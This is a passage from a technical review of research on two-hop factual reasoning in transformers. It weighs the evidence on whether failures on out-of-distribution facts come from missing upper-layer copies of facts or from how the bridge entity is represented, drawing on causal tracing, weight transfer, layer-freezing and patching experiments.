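The 2024 paper's only direct evidence on OOD queries is a check reported in a footnote. Wang and colleagues verified that the layer 5 states encode the bridge entity and the second relation, as they do in ID queries. For "Ines, mentor, birthplace", the upper layers therefore receive both Oskar and "birthplace". From this check, the model's wrong answer, and the argument about incentives, they conclude that the OOD facts are "simply not stored in the upper layers".

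The causal tracing used only training chains, which contain only ID facts, so it did not test whether the upper layers store facts seen only in isolation. The model would be expected to answer wrongly if the upper layers had no copy of Oskar's birthplace, but it could also do so if they had a copy that Oskar's hidden state at layer 5 failed to activate. The logit lens cannot distinguish these cases, because it shows only that the output layer can decode Oskar from that state, and the upper layers, which have different weights, may not be able to.

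Later papers present the claim with different degrees of certainty. Zhang and Chen write that in a transformer with distinct layers the second hop "needs its own copy of each fact", and that Wang and colleagues trace the OOD failure to this. Venuto and Venuto refer to a "previously hypothesized" mismatch between the two-hop circuit and the way the model encounters OOD facts. Venuto and Venuto's wording fits the evidence better, because the need for a second copy follows from the order of the layers, but the absence of that copy for OOD facts was a hypothesis in 2024.

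It is also doubtful whether causal tracing could have settled the matter, because it replaces hidden states, while facts are stored in weights. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that tracing can be a poor guide to where a fact is stored. Earlier researchers had used a form of causal tracing to choose which layer to edit when changing a fact in a language model. If tracing located the stored fact, edits should work best at the layers where tracing finds the strongest effect.

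Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The strength of the tracing effect explained 1.6% of the variance in edit success, while the choice of layer explained 94.7%. Both together explained 94.8%. Edits to layer 6 nearly always worked, even for facts that tracing placed in other layers. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit in one can override information from others. They conclude that causal tracing shows where hidden states carry information about a fact, but not which layer to edit to change that fact.

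Their version of tracing added noise to the subject and then restored the original states across several adjacent layers at once (five by default), and they used a large pretrained model. The result therefore does not show that the circuit of Wang and colleagues is wrong. The circuit is a claim about which states carry the bridge entity and the second relation, which tracing is suited to testing, but the circuit does not show which weights contain which facts.

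*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) identifies a more specific problem. Replacing a hidden state overwrites everything earlier layers have contributed to it, so the experiment can't distinguish a component that retrieves a fact from one that passes on a fact retrieved earlier. In the running example, the lower layers might find Pavel and then add several facts about him, including his birthplace, Turku, to the state at "mentor". The upper layers would only have to select the fact that matches "birthplace". Replacing the state at layer 5 would still change the answer, even though the weights that supplied Turku would be below layer 5.

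Even then, the model would need two copies of Pavel's birthplace to use that fact as both a first and a second hop. The weights that add his facts must come after the weights that identify him, wherever the layer boundary falls. This part of the account depends on the architecture, not the tracing results.

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained language models on new facts, mostly about invented films, and then transferred selected weights, rather than hidden states, from each fine-tuned model to its original version. Transferring the weights active at the first entity and those active at the last token before the answer recovered nearly all of the new knowledge. At the last token, retrieval relied partly on feed-forward networks in the final layers. Language models can therefore acquire new facts in their upper layers as well, so a fact that never appears in chains during training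 is not necessarily stored only in the lower layers.

A similar transfer could test the storage account directly. Researchers could train a grokked transformer further on new isolated facts, then copy only the changed upper-layer weights into the earlier version. If the upper layers play no part in storing isolated facts, the earlier version should still be unable to answer questions about the new ones.

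### Counting copies by model size

*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) tested the two-copy claim without looking at hidden states. Earlier work found that a fully trained transformer can store about two bits of factual information per parameter. If a model has to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions, it should need correspondingly more parameters.

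They generated profiles of between 1,000 and 250,000 fictional people. Each person had a random name, 17 relations to other people, such as a parent or a boss, and four other properties, such as a birth city. For N people, let A be the number of bits needed to specify all the answers about one person, and let n be the number of bits needed to specify that person's name. The information the model has to store is then:

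Each fact once: N × (n + A)

Each fact twice: N × (n + 2A)

Every two-hop answer separately: N × (n + 17A)

For 10,000 people, each name takes about 39 bits and each relation about 13. If we leave out the four properties for simplicity, storing each fact once takes about 264 bits per person, so at two bits per parameter the model would need about 1.3 million parameters. Storing each fact twice takes about 490 bits per person and would need 2.5 million parameters, while memorizing all the two-hop answers takes about 3,880 bits per person and would need 19 million.

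Johnston and colleagues trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters. When the models had to answer two-hop questions directly, the hypothesis that they learned each fact twice fitted the results far better than either alternative. When the models wrote out the intermediate person first, their capacity exceeded the estimate for two copies and approached the estimate for one. This is consistent with the models reusing the same stored facts after writing out the intermediate person.

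Johnston and colleagues do not consider this conclusive. Their models stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter when trained on single facts, and the results for two-hop questions followed curves instead of a straight line. The method also counts copies without showing which layers contain them. Still, the evidence supports the claim that composing facts in a single forward pass requires redundant storage, and its weaknesses are unrelated to those of causal tracing.

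Another finding from the same models fits the storage account less well. Johnston and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the bridge entity from hidden states. The probes did no better on models that seemed to compose facts than on models that seemed to memorize answers. Multi-token names may have made the bridge entity harder to find, but they probably don't fully explain the result. When Wang and colleagues gave each entity a two-token name, a linear probe recovered the second token perfectly from layer 5 after grokking.

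Johnston and colleagues also removed certain facts from one position in all training chains while keeping them as single-fact questions. The models could not use a fact as a second hop if it had never appeared there in training chains, as the storage account predicts. But they also could not use a fact as a first hop if it had never appeared there, whereas Ye and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found that models eventually answered OI queries. Johnston and colleagues typically trained for about 10 million steps, so stopping too early is unlikely to explain the difference.

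The format of the questions may explain the difference. In the three-token queries of Wang and colleagues, the model has to retrieve Oskar at "mentor" whether "Ines, mentor" stands alone or another relation follows. Johnston and colleagues used English questions that ended in a question mark, so a model could wait until the question mark to retrieve a single fact. In a two-hop question, the text continues after the first relation, and the model has to retrieve the first fact before the question mark. If so, the lower copy of an isolated fact serves as a first hop only when the model has to retrieve the fact at the same position in single-fact and two-hop queries.

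### A copy that the second hop can use

Research on pretrained models suggests that where a fact is stored matters, but that storing it in the upper layers is not enough. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) found that these models also resolve the bridge entity in the lower layers and the second hop in the upper ones. When a model answered a query incorrectly, copying a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one, a technique called back-patching, often led it to the right answer. The storage account would predict this if the earlier layers contained the second fact and the later ones did not, but back-patching also gives the model more layers in which to finish its computation.

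Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tried to store first-hop facts in earlier layers than second-hop facts from the start. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers, on invented facts about married couples and their birthplaces. They trained only layers 0 to 12 on the first-hop facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the second-hop facts. They then trained all layers on two-hop questions about some of the couples, and went through the whole sequence twice. On two-hop questions about the remaining couples, the model still performed at about chance when it had to answer directly.

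Balesni and colleagues point out that if order were the only obstacle, even facts spread randomly across the layers would be in the right order about half the time, so accuracy should be around 50% without any intervention. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on a few hundred couples rather than training one to grok, and the final stage of training could have changed where the earlier facts were stored. But their experiment shows that training upper layers on a fact does not guarantee that the model can use it as a second hop.

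The model had learned the birthplaces from questions that named the person, but in a two-hop question the upper layers receive that person only as a hidden state. When Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers of their small transformer on OOD facts in the form of hidden states, accuracy on IO and OO queries rose substantially. For the storage account to hold, the upper layers must therefore not only store a fact but also be able to retrieve it from the lower layers' representation of the bridge entity.

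## What the upper layers learn from isolated facts

When the model answers "Oskar, birthplace", the query passes through all eight layers, including the upper ones that would have to supply Leeds in a chain. The storage account assumes that the lower layers find the answer, so training does not push the upper layers to learn the fact. Wang and colleagues traced only chains, so they did not test this assumption. Zhang and colleagues compared isolated queries with chains in two experiments, then tried to give the upper layers the facts they seemed to lack.

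### Blocking attention

The model predicts the answer to "Oskar, birthplace" at the position of "birthplace", which can get information about Oskar only through attention. If the model still answers "Leeds" when researchers block attention from "birthplace" to "Oskar" in certain layers, it did not need that attention in those layers.

Zhang and colleagues blocked one attention connection in three neighbouring layers at a time, moving this window up through the network. For atomic facts, they stopped the relation from attending to the subject. For two-hop queries, they stopped the second relation from attending to the first relation, where the bridge entity forms.

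| Query | Blocked connection | Effect in the lower layers | Effect in layers 6 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oskar, birthplace | from "birthplace" to "Oskar" | accuracy drops markedly | accuracy hardly changes |
| Nora, mentor, birthplace | from "birthplace" to "mentor" | accuracy hardly changes | accuracy drops almost to zero |

The results for chains agree with the two-stage circuit. Blocking the connection in the lower layers does no harm, because "mentor" can still attend to "Nora" and retrieve Pavel, which the upper layers then read. Causal tracing, which replaces states, had suggested the same division between lower and upper layers. This experiment instead cuts a connection between states.

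The results for atomic facts are new. By layer 6, nearly all the information needed from "Oskar" has reached the "birthplace" position, but this does not show that the model has retrieved "Leeds" by then. Attention could have carried Oskar's identity to this position by layer 5, and the feed-forward networks in layers 6 to 8 could then look up his birthplace without further attention.

The drop in accuracy when the lower layers are blocked also bears on the storage account, though Zhang and colleagues do not discuss this. On that account, the upper layers have their own copy of (Pavel, birthplace, Turku), which they use in chains. When a block in the lower layers disrupts the query "Pavel, birthplace", the upper layers could in principle use this copy, since "birthplace" can still attend to "Pavel" above the blocked layers. But accuracy drops markedly, even though most atomic facts are ID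 facts and should therefore have an upper copy. The upper layers probably can't make full use of their copy when Pavel is the first token of the query instead of the result of a lookup. If so, the experiment can't show whether an OOD fact has an upper copy, because the model fails even on facts that do have one when the lower layers can't find the answer.

### A linear map from layer 5 to the output

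The second experiment tested how much work remains after each layer. Zhang and colleagues took the hidden state at the relation in an atomic query and looked for a single matrix W that turns it into the state at the last layer:

final state ≈ W × state at an earlier layer

They fitted W on some of the facts and tested it on others, measuring the fit by mean squared error and cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. From layer 5 onwards, the fit was almost perfect.

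The good fit on new facts shows that the model has usually found the answer by layer 5, a question the attention experiment left open. Because the facts are random, a matrix fitted on other facts has no information about where Oskar was born. If the layer 5 state contained only Oskar and "birthplace", the matrix could not predict the final state. But if the state already represents Leeds, the matrix only has to convert Leeds from the layer 5 format to the last layer's format. It can learn this from the other facts that end in Leeds, of which there are about 20 on average.

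For two-hop queries, Zhang and colleagues applied the same test at the second relation. The fit was much worse at layer 5 and improved gradually in the layers above. They conclude that the upper layers need non-linear operations to combine the bridge entity with the second relation.

The test does not establish that conclusion, though it may be true. In "Nora, mentor, birthplace", the layer 5 state at "birthplace" represents only the relation, while Pavel is represented at "mentor". No function of the "birthplace" state alone, linear or not, could produce Turku. The poor fit shows that some of the necessary information is still at another position, which blocking attention had already shown. A test of whether the second lookup is linear would have to start from the layer 5 states at both positions.

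Zhang and colleagues report one result for all atomic facts in each experiment. Only 5% of the atomic facts in the training data are OOD facts, so an average over a random sample could hide a difference in how the model handles them. Their results on OI queries make this unlikely for most OOD facts. The model answers over 80% of these queries correctly, which it can do only if it finishes looking up the OOD fact early enough to leave layers for the second lookup.

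The OI results do not rule out that the model at first retrieved OOD facts too late in the network, which could explain why OI queries take so long to succeed. Fitting the matrix separately for OOD facts at earlier checkpoints would test this. If retrieval moves to lower layers during training, the fit at layer 5 should be poor at first and improve as OI accuracy rises.

### The mapping account

Zhang and colleagues use these measurements to derive what can be called the mapping account. In an isolated query, the upper layers receive the answer and only have to learn to pass it to the output, whereas in a two-hop query they receive a bridge entity and a relation and must compute the answer. Training on (Oskar, birthplace, Leeds) in isolation thus teaches the upper layers to turn a representation of Leeds into the token "Leeds", but not to get from Oskar to Leeds. Zhang and colleagues call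 this a mismatch between training and inference, and write that on an IO or OO query the upper layers "attempt to apply a learned mapping where reasoning is required".

This account is very close to the storage account. On both, the lower layers already answer the isolated query, so the upper layers don't learn to retrieve an OOD fact. The two also predict the same results for the four query types and for Ye and colleagues' removal experiment.

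The two accounts would be rivals if the upper layers could not perform lookups at all, but the results suggest that they can. This is an inference that Zhang and colleagues did not test. The upper layers complete new II queries almost perfectly, so they can retrieve nearly all of the 38,000 ID facts from a bridge entity and a relation. They can also use Oskar as a bridge entity with other relations, and "birthplace" as a second relation with other bridge entities, but they cannot use the two together.

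No general skill could close that gap, because the facts are random and can't be inferred from other facts. For the upper layers of this model, being able to "reason over" Oskar and "birthplace" means having weights that link the two to Leeds. This link is the upper copy in the storage account.

Learning to pass on answers doesn't prevent the upper layers from looking them up. The model also trains on every ID fact in isolation, and those facts still work as second hops. For example, the upper layers learn to pass on Turku when the query is "Pavel, birthplace", but they can still find Turku when Pavel is the bridge entity. If passing on answers had interfered with lookups, the mapping account could still have differed from the storage account.

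The mapping account is therefore better understood as a version of the storage account whose premise has been measured. Wang and colleagues assumed that the upper layers don't need to look anything up for isolated facts, and Zhang and colleagues have shown that the lookup is usually complete by layer 5. The claim that the upper layers contain no copy of the OOD facts is still an inference, since a copy could exist without being needed.

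### Giving the upper layers the missing facts

If the upper layers lack only particular facts, it should be possible to repair the failure by training them on those facts. Zhang and colleagues first tried this with hidden states as input. They began with the model that had completed 3.5 million steps of standard training, because the layer 5 state for an entity depends much less on the fact that produced it by then. They then repeated the following steps:

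1. They continued standard training for a while, so that the model would not lose the abilities it already had.
2. They ran training chains through the model and collected its layer 5 states for every entity, at the position of the first relation, and for every relation, at the position of the second.
3. For each OOD fact, such as (Oskar, birthplace, Leeds), they fed the states for Oskar and "birthplace" into layer 6 and trained layers 6 to 8 to output Leeds.

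Accuracy on both IO and OO queries rose substantially. The procedure took 7,750 steps and less than an hour, compared with 263 hours for the standard training before it. Since the 3.5 million earlier steps had left both scores near zero, a few thousand more steps of standard training can't explain the rise.

Zhang and colleagues correctly stress that the model still saw no chains containing OOD facts, but the upper layers were trained on exactly the step that had been missing. The state for Oskar came from chains in which he was the bridge entity, so from layer 6 onwards the training input closely resembled what "Nora, neighbour, birthplace" would produce. The experiment shows that the upper layers can store the OOD facts and that the layer 5 states carry enough information to retrieve them, but not that a model can learn to compose these facts without being trained on them as second hops.

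In two further experiments, Zhang and colleagues used embeddings instead of layer 5 states. An embedding is the vector that represents a token before any layer has processed it. After each pass through the ordinary training data, they fed the subject and relation embeddings of every atomic fact, both ID and OOD, straight into layer 5 and trained the upper four layers to output the object. The upper half of the network learned all 40,000 facts as if it were a separate small model.

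In the last experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed all atomic facts from the ordinary training data, so the full network trained only on chains. In each pass, they also trained the lower four layers and the upper four layers separately on the embeddings of all atomic facts.

| Training | OI queries | IO queries | OO queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | over 80% | almost zero | almost zero |
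| Upper four layers also trained on embeddings | about 6% | nearly 100% | about 4% |
| Both halves trained separately on embeddings | 25% | high | 15% |

IO accuracy in the second row is near-perfect, so practically every OOD fact now works as a second hop. This is more surprising than the result with layer 5 states, because the upper layers learned the OOD facts from embeddings, but in a chain they receive the bridge entity as a hidden state. If the upper layers stored facts separately for the two kinds of input, the new facts would not have carried over to chains. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the training forces the intermediate states to resemble the embeddings, since the same weights have to process both.

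The low OO accuracy in the same row must come mainly from the first hop. OO queries end with an OOD fact, as IO queries do, and the model can now use such facts in the second hop. But OO queries also begin with an OOD fact, and the model answers only about 6% of OI queries, which begin the same way. If about 6% of these first lookups succeed and nearly all second lookups do, OO accuracy should be about 6%, close to the 4% that Zhang and colleagues observed. The intervention made OOD facts usable in the second hop but mostly unusable in the first, where they had worked in over 80% of cases after standard training.

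Zhang and colleagues blame a conflict in how the upper layers are trained. In the ordinary training data, these layers receive atomic facts as finished answers, while in the additional training they receive them as pairs to look up. Zhang and colleagues trained the model's two halves separately to remove this conflict. Accuracy on OI queries rose from 6% to 25%, which they take as support for their explanation.

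The support is limited, because OI accuracy was still far below its level after standard training. The last experiment also made the lower half find the object of every atomic fact without help from the upper half, which could by itself have made OOD facts more usable as first hops. A conflict between the two kinds of practice may therefore be part of the problem, but the experiment does not isolate its effect.

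### A sufficient remedy and the cause of the failure

All three interventions let the model use OOD facts as second hops, even though no training chain contained those facts and the layers did not share weights. In this model, a copy of the fact in the upper layers is enough for the second hop if it works with the available form of the bridge entity.

This does not prove that the missing copy was the only cause of the failure. The new training may have given layers 6 to 8 the fact for the first time, or it may only have connected Oskar's layer 5 state to a copy they already had. Accuracy would rise in both cases. The second possibility is worth considering because a model can store a fact and still fail to access it, even when all its layers use the same weights. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* reports that such a model failed to use a newly learned fact as the second hop even though it had correctly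 recovered the bridge entity.

Training the upper layers on only half of the OOD facts and testing them on the other half could distinguish the two possibilities. If the upper layers lack the facts themselves, IO accuracy should rise only for the half they trained on. If it also rose for the other half, that would mean the upper layers already contained those facts and had only learned to access them. Zhang and colleagues trained on all OOD facts at once, so their results do not show which explanation is correct.

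Learning speed could provide similar evidence. Researchers could compare how quickly the upper layers learn (Oskar, birthplace, Leeds) with how quickly those in another copy of the model learn a false version that ends in Porto. If the upper layers already hold a hidden copy of the true fact, they should learn it faster. The 7,750 steps in the original experiment are no evidence of such a head start, because with the batches of 4,096 examples that Zhang and colleagues used, one step could cover all 2,000 OOD facts.

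### Where pretrained models need a new fact

In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tested the role of storage more directly, in a pretrained language model. They distinguish the components that store a new fact from the "extractive structures" that use it. Some of these structures work upstream of the fact, turning a question into the right input for the lookup, while others work downstream, turning the result into an answer.

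They fine-tuned the 32-layer model OLMo-7b on invented facts that could each form a chain with something the model already knew. In one dataset, the new fact was the first hop. For example, the model learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo and had to say which language people speak in his city. In the other dataset, the new fact was the second hop. The model learned that John Doe is the mayor of London and had to name the mayor of the city that contains Tower Bridge.

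Each dataset used 20 names and 20 cities. Feng and colleagues measured the average rank of the correct answer, with 0 as a perfect score. Random guessing among 20 answers would give 9.5. To find out where a fact has to be stored, they froze some layers so fine-tuning could change only the rest.

| Layers frozen during fine-tuning | New fact as first hop | New fact as second hop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
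| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

In the first three conditions, the model recalled the new facts perfectly when asked about them directly. It could therefore learn a fact in either part of the network, but it needed the earlier layers to use that fact well as a first hop and the last eight to use it well as a second hop. This helps explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits to a fact can succeed in layers where causal tracing does not locate it. An edit may allow direct recall but still leave the fact in the wrong layers for use in a chain. Feng and colleagues conclude that editing methods should change a fact throughout the network.

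Freezing the first 24 layers even improved the use of a new fact as a second hop, from 1.80 to 0.50. The storage account can explain this improvement, because the later layers have to learn the fact themselves when the earlier layers can't learn part of it. Feng and colleagues do not test this explanation, but the effect is in the direction it predicts.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned all layers and then reset the last eight to their original weights. The model could still name the mayor of London, with an average rank of 0.10, but its rank for the mayor of the city containing Tower Bridge worsened from 1.80 to 6.30. This is the condition that the storage account attributes to grokked transformers, in which a model can recall a fact but lacks the later copy that the second hop needs. Zhang and colleagues showed that adding an upper copy is enough for the second hop in a small transformer,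 and this experiment shows that undoing the later layers' changes largely disables it in a pretrained one.

The same experiment also shows that the two kinds of model differ and that the mapping account does not hold for every transformer. OLMo-7b saw the fact about London's mayor only in isolation, but ordinary fine-tuning still stored it in the last eight layers well enough to support a second hop. If isolated facts always taught the upper layers only to pass on answers, those layers would have held nothing useful to reset.

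Pretrained models may differ because fine-tuning lets them retrieve some new facts partly in the final layers, as Nief and colleagues found. Fine-tuning OLMo-7b to complete "The mayor of London is" can therefore train its later layers to do the same lookup that the question about Tower Bridge requires. In the grokked transformer, isolated queries do not train the upper layers to do this lookup, because the lower layers have usually found the answer by layer 5. Feng and colleagues also made only eight passes through their facts, whereas the small transformer makes thousands, during which weight decay can remove whatever the training data do not require.

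The task was also easier than the synthetic one. All new facts in the second dataset concerned mayors, so the model only had to associate each city with a name. In the graph of Wang and colleagues, each entity has 20 facts, and the model has to combine the entity with the right relation. The results depended on the learning rate, and the effects were weaker in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B. All three learned to use new facts as first hops at some learning rates, but did less well with new facts as second hops.

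### How a second hop can form

Feng and colleagues also studied how a model acquires the components that use a fact. They assigned a random animal to each city and invented two relations, "dax" and "wug". If John Doe "dax" Tokyo and Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then John Doe "wug" the tiger. The training text contained both "dax" and "wug" statements about 80 people, but never stated a city's animal directly. They then trained the model on the "dax" facts about 20 other people and tested whether it could infer those people's animals.

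The model did much better when it learned people's cities before their animals, or both together, than when it learned the animals first. It learned the training statements equally well in every order. Feng and colleagues explain that a model that already knows John Doe's city can learn to retrieve the city and associate it with the tiger. A model that does not yet know his city, they say, can only associate the tiger with his name, which does not help with other people.

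In this experiment, the link from Tokyo to the tiger appears only as a second hop and never in isolation, so it is the opposite of an OOD fact. The model could still combine it with new first-hop facts. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding that a small transformer can learn to answer new II queries from chains alone.

Feng and colleagues tested whether such links exist separately from the facts about people by transferring weight changes between models. They trained one copy of the model on the original "dax" facts and then on the corresponding animals, and recorded how its weights changed in the second phase. They added this change to another copy, which had learned different cities for the same people. The average rank of the animals implied by these cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13. When the change came from a model trained only on people and animals, the rank was 8.38.

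The transferred weights thus contained links from cities to animals that worked regardless of who lived where. They also contained some memorized answers, since the rank of the animals from the original training data improved too, to 3.30. This is good evidence that a model can store its second hops separately from its first. It is weaker evidence of where the model stores them. Feng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the components that the transferred change affected and those that process the city in a new query (r² of 0.10 for feed-forward networks and 0.07 for attention heads).

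### When both facts are new

The results of Feng and colleagues seem to conflict with those of Balesni and colleagues, who taught Llama 3 8B first-hop facts in lower layers than second-hop facts. This training lowered the model's loss on new two-hop questions only slightly.

The choice of layers may account for part of the conflict. Feng and colleagues found that in OLMo-7b, which has 32 layers, a new fact has to reach the last eight to work well as a second hop. When they restricted fine-tuning to the first 24 layers, new facts worked poorly as second hops. Balesni and colleagues placed the second-hop facts in layers 12 to 24 of Llama 3 8B, which also has 32 layers, so the facts were almost entirely below the last eight. The two models may perform the second lookup in different layers, but the negative result from Balesni and colleagues is weak evidence against the importance of layer placement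 until someone repeats their experiment with the last eight layers.

But layer placement can't explain everything. Balesni and colleagues also fine-tuned all layers together, which was enough to store second-hop facts in the later layers of OLMo-7b. The model recalled the individual facts perfectly and had trained on two-hop questions about 450 other couples, but its accuracy on two-hop questions about the isolated facts was still at chance. They found the same failure in Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

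Another difference is that Feng and colleagues always combined one new fact with one that the model knew from pretraining, whereas both facts were new in the failed experiments of Balesni and colleagues. When Balesni and colleagues taught Llama only new first-hop facts, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, and asked who created that language, the model did sometimes combine the facts, answering about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly over 17 datasets. It recalled more than 99% of the first facts and about 65% of the second, so it still failed on most questions for which it probably knew both.

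Balesni and colleagues conclude that models can compose separately learned facts as long as one of them comes from pretraining. Their experiment supports this only for new first-hop facts, because the second-hop fact always came from pretraining. Feng and colleagues provide the evidence for new second-hop facts, using facts about cities and mayors.

It is also unclear whether the difference comes from the age of the facts or the familiarity of the bridge entity. In all the successful experiments, the bridge entity was something that appeared many times in pretraining, such as London, Tokyo or a programming language. In the failed ones, it was a fictional person. A pretrained model may already have a representation of London that its later layers can use, whereas a few paraphrases of two facts may not be enough to create one for a fictional spouse. Testing chains of two new facts with a real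 city as the bridge entity would distinguish between these explanations.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in how the model represents the bridge entity. When a model learns who someone's spouse is, it learns to produce the spouse's name as an output. In a two-hop question, it has to use the same person as the input to another lookup, and a representation that suits one role may not suit the other. They also tried to train the model to represent the bridge entity at layer 10, using an additional loss based on the logit lens. The model learned to do so for the couples in its two-hop training questions but not for new ones, so the experiment could not show whether having that representation would have helped.

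*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) supports a similar explanation with evidence from knowledge editing, where fine-tuning replaces a fact the model already knows. In Qwen2.5-7B, the second hop begins to use the bridge entity in the early to middle layers. Inserting the model's own representation of the correct entity between layers 2 and 10 raised second-hop accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%, while inserting it in late layers did not help. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model could state the new fact, but in the early to middle layers the hidden state at the bridge position was about as far from the new entity as before the edit.

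On this view, fine-tuning teaches the model to output the new entity without representing it early enough, or in the right form, for the next lookup. That could explain why Balesni and colleagues gained so little from putting the facts in the right order. Shi's edited models may have an additional difficulty because the old fact can compete with the new one. The fictional people in Balesni and colleagues' data had no earlier spouses for the model to confuse with the new ones.

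## Whether the upper layers can read the bridge entity

Shi and Balesni and colleagues suspected that a fine-tuned model can find the right bridge entity but represent it in a form that suits the output, not the next lookup. The same idea, the format account, could explain failures in grokked transformers. On this account, the first hop delivers the bridge entity as a vector, and the weights that perform the second hop respond only to the kinds of vectors they received in training. If the vector for Oskar is of another kind, the second lookup fails, even though the first one found Oskar and the upper layers store the right fact about him.

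On the storage account, composition fails because of what the upper layers store, so success should depend on the second fact. The format account instead attributes the failure to the form in which the upper layers receive the bridge entity. Success should then depend on the first fact, because the model uses it to reach the bridge entity. The most obvious evidence for the format account is the slow progress on OI queries, which the number of stored copies alone does not explain.

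### Moving the bridge entity between queries

Causal tracing does not show what a state represents, so Ye and colleagues use a stricter test, which they call cross-query semantic patching. They take the state at the first relation of one query and insert it at the same layer and position in another. They work out in advance which answer should follow if the state functions as a bridge entity.

For example, the state at "neighbour" after "Nora" should represent Oskar. The model normally answers the query "Vera, brother, employer" with the employer of Pavel, Vera's brother. The test succeeds only if inserting the Oskar state at "brother" changes the answer to Halden Press, where Oskar works.

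Patching worked mainly at the first relation in the middle layers, which agrees with the two-stage circuit, and Ye and colleagues used layer 5 for the rest of their analysis. While the model had only memorized its training data, the patching success rate was close to zero everywhere. They then tested states from ID facts once II queries began to succeed, and states from OOD facts once OI queries did. They did not test the most informative combination, states from OOD facts while II queries succeed and OI queries still fail.

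Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test throughout training, including that period. They took a training chain such as "Nora, neighbour, employer" and replaced the layer 5 state at "neighbour" with a state for Oskar from a different isolated fact. The replacement came either from another ID fact that ends in Oskar or from an OOD fact such as (Ines, mentor, Oskar). They then checked whether the model still answered "Halden Press".

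They also replaced the state with random noise. This lowered accuracy, which confirmed that the model was using that position. A model that has memorized a chain may already hold the answer at the second relation, so they replaced the state there too, with one from a query that has a different answer.

Early in training, replacements with states from either ID or OOD facts usually failed. Those from ID facts then succeeded more often as accuracy on II queries rose, and those from OOD facts did so later, as accuracy on OI queries rose.

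The second of these parallels is weaker evidence than it looks, because from layer 6 onwards, a chain with the "Ines, mentor" state inserted is almost the same computation as the OI query "Ines, mentor, employer". If the two-stage account of the circuit is right, the two success rates must rise together, whatever causes the delay.

For part of training, the upper layers can usually retrieve Halden Press when Oskar comes from an ID fact, but not when he comes from an OOD fact. The second fact and the weights are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the state that represents Oskar, not from a missing copy of the second fact in the upper layers.

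### Decodable but not usable

One possible reason is that the model still retrieves OOD facts too late in the network, so the OOD state does not yet contain Oskar at layer 5. Ye and colleagues measured how often they could decode the bridge entity from layer 5 at each stage of training. Their immediate probe applies the logit lens to the layer 5 state. Their full-run probe inserts the state into a random query, runs the remaining layers, and decodes the result.

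| Source of the state | Probe | Training data memorized | II succeeds, OI fails | OI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID facts | immediate | 92.1% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| OOD facts | immediate | 67.7% | 81.3% | 99.8% |
| ID facts | full-run | 97.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| OOD facts | full-run | 83.7% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

At the stage where the model still fails OI queries, the full-run probe recovers the bridge entity from 98.6% of the OOD states. Ye and colleagues conclude that a state can be decodable without being usable for reasoning. They also write that ID and OOD states do not differ significantly at this stage, but that is true only of the full-run probe, since the immediate probe shows a gap of 17.5 percentage points.

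The gap matters because the full-run probe can succeed even if the model has not retrieved Oskar by layer 5. The layer 5 state might contain only "Ines" and "mentor", and the feed-forward networks in layers 6 to 8 could complete the lookup. Late retrieval could therefore affect the 18.7% of OOD states that the immediate probe cannot decode. In the other 81.3%, the bridge entity is already readable at layer 5, so late retrieval cannot be the main reason OI queries fail.

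This weakens any argument that uses the logit lens to show that the first hop succeeded, including Wang and colleagues' check of layer 5 in OOD queries. Their test queries were all OO queries, which may fail for two reasons at once. IO queries avoid this ambiguity because their first fact is an ID fact.

Conversely, a model can use a bridge entity that it cannot name. Ye and colleagues trained a model on chains and isolated OOD facts but on no isolated ID facts. Early in training, the model correctly answered some ID facts on their own, such as "Nora, mentor". Its accuracy on these facts then declined, while its accuracy on II queries, such as the birthplace of Nora's mentor, continued to rise.

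The format account explains why the same training set produced a model that never learned OI queries. Isolated OOD facts require states that the output layer can decode, whereas the chains require states that the upper layers can use for another lookup. In this model, the two kinds of state took different forms. Nothing in the training data required "Ines, mentor" to produce Oskar in the form the chains used.

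### Why OI queries succeed late

In ordinary training, isolated ID facts connect the two forms because both uses depend on the same state, at "mentor" after "Nora". The output layer must decode Pavel from this state to predict the isolated fact, and the upper layers must use it to look up facts about Pavel in the chains.

In a further experiment that supports this, Ye and colleagues removed only some of the isolated ID facts and kept the chains that began with them. The model still learned to answer queries about the removed facts, at about the time it learned II queries. Its training data included other isolated facts ending in the same entities, so it could name a bridge entity that it had learned only through chains.

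For OOD facts, the state at "mentor" after "Ines" only has to give Oskar the highest output score, and many vectors do so. Some may point in quite different directions from the Oskar states that the upper layers receive in training chains.

To follow these directions during training, Ye and colleagues used cosine similarity. For each bridge entity b, they averaged the layer 5 states that ID facts produce, which gives a central vector c(b). They then calculated two scores:

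ID cohesion = average cosine similarity between the ID states for b and c(b)

OOD alignment = average cosine similarity between the OOD states for b and c(b)

ID cohesion rose together with accuracy on II queries. OOD alignment began to rise later, together with accuracy on OI queries. A two-dimensional projection of one randomly chosen entity's states illustrates the sequence. The states were scattered at first, then the ID states formed a cluster, and finally the OOD states moved towards it.

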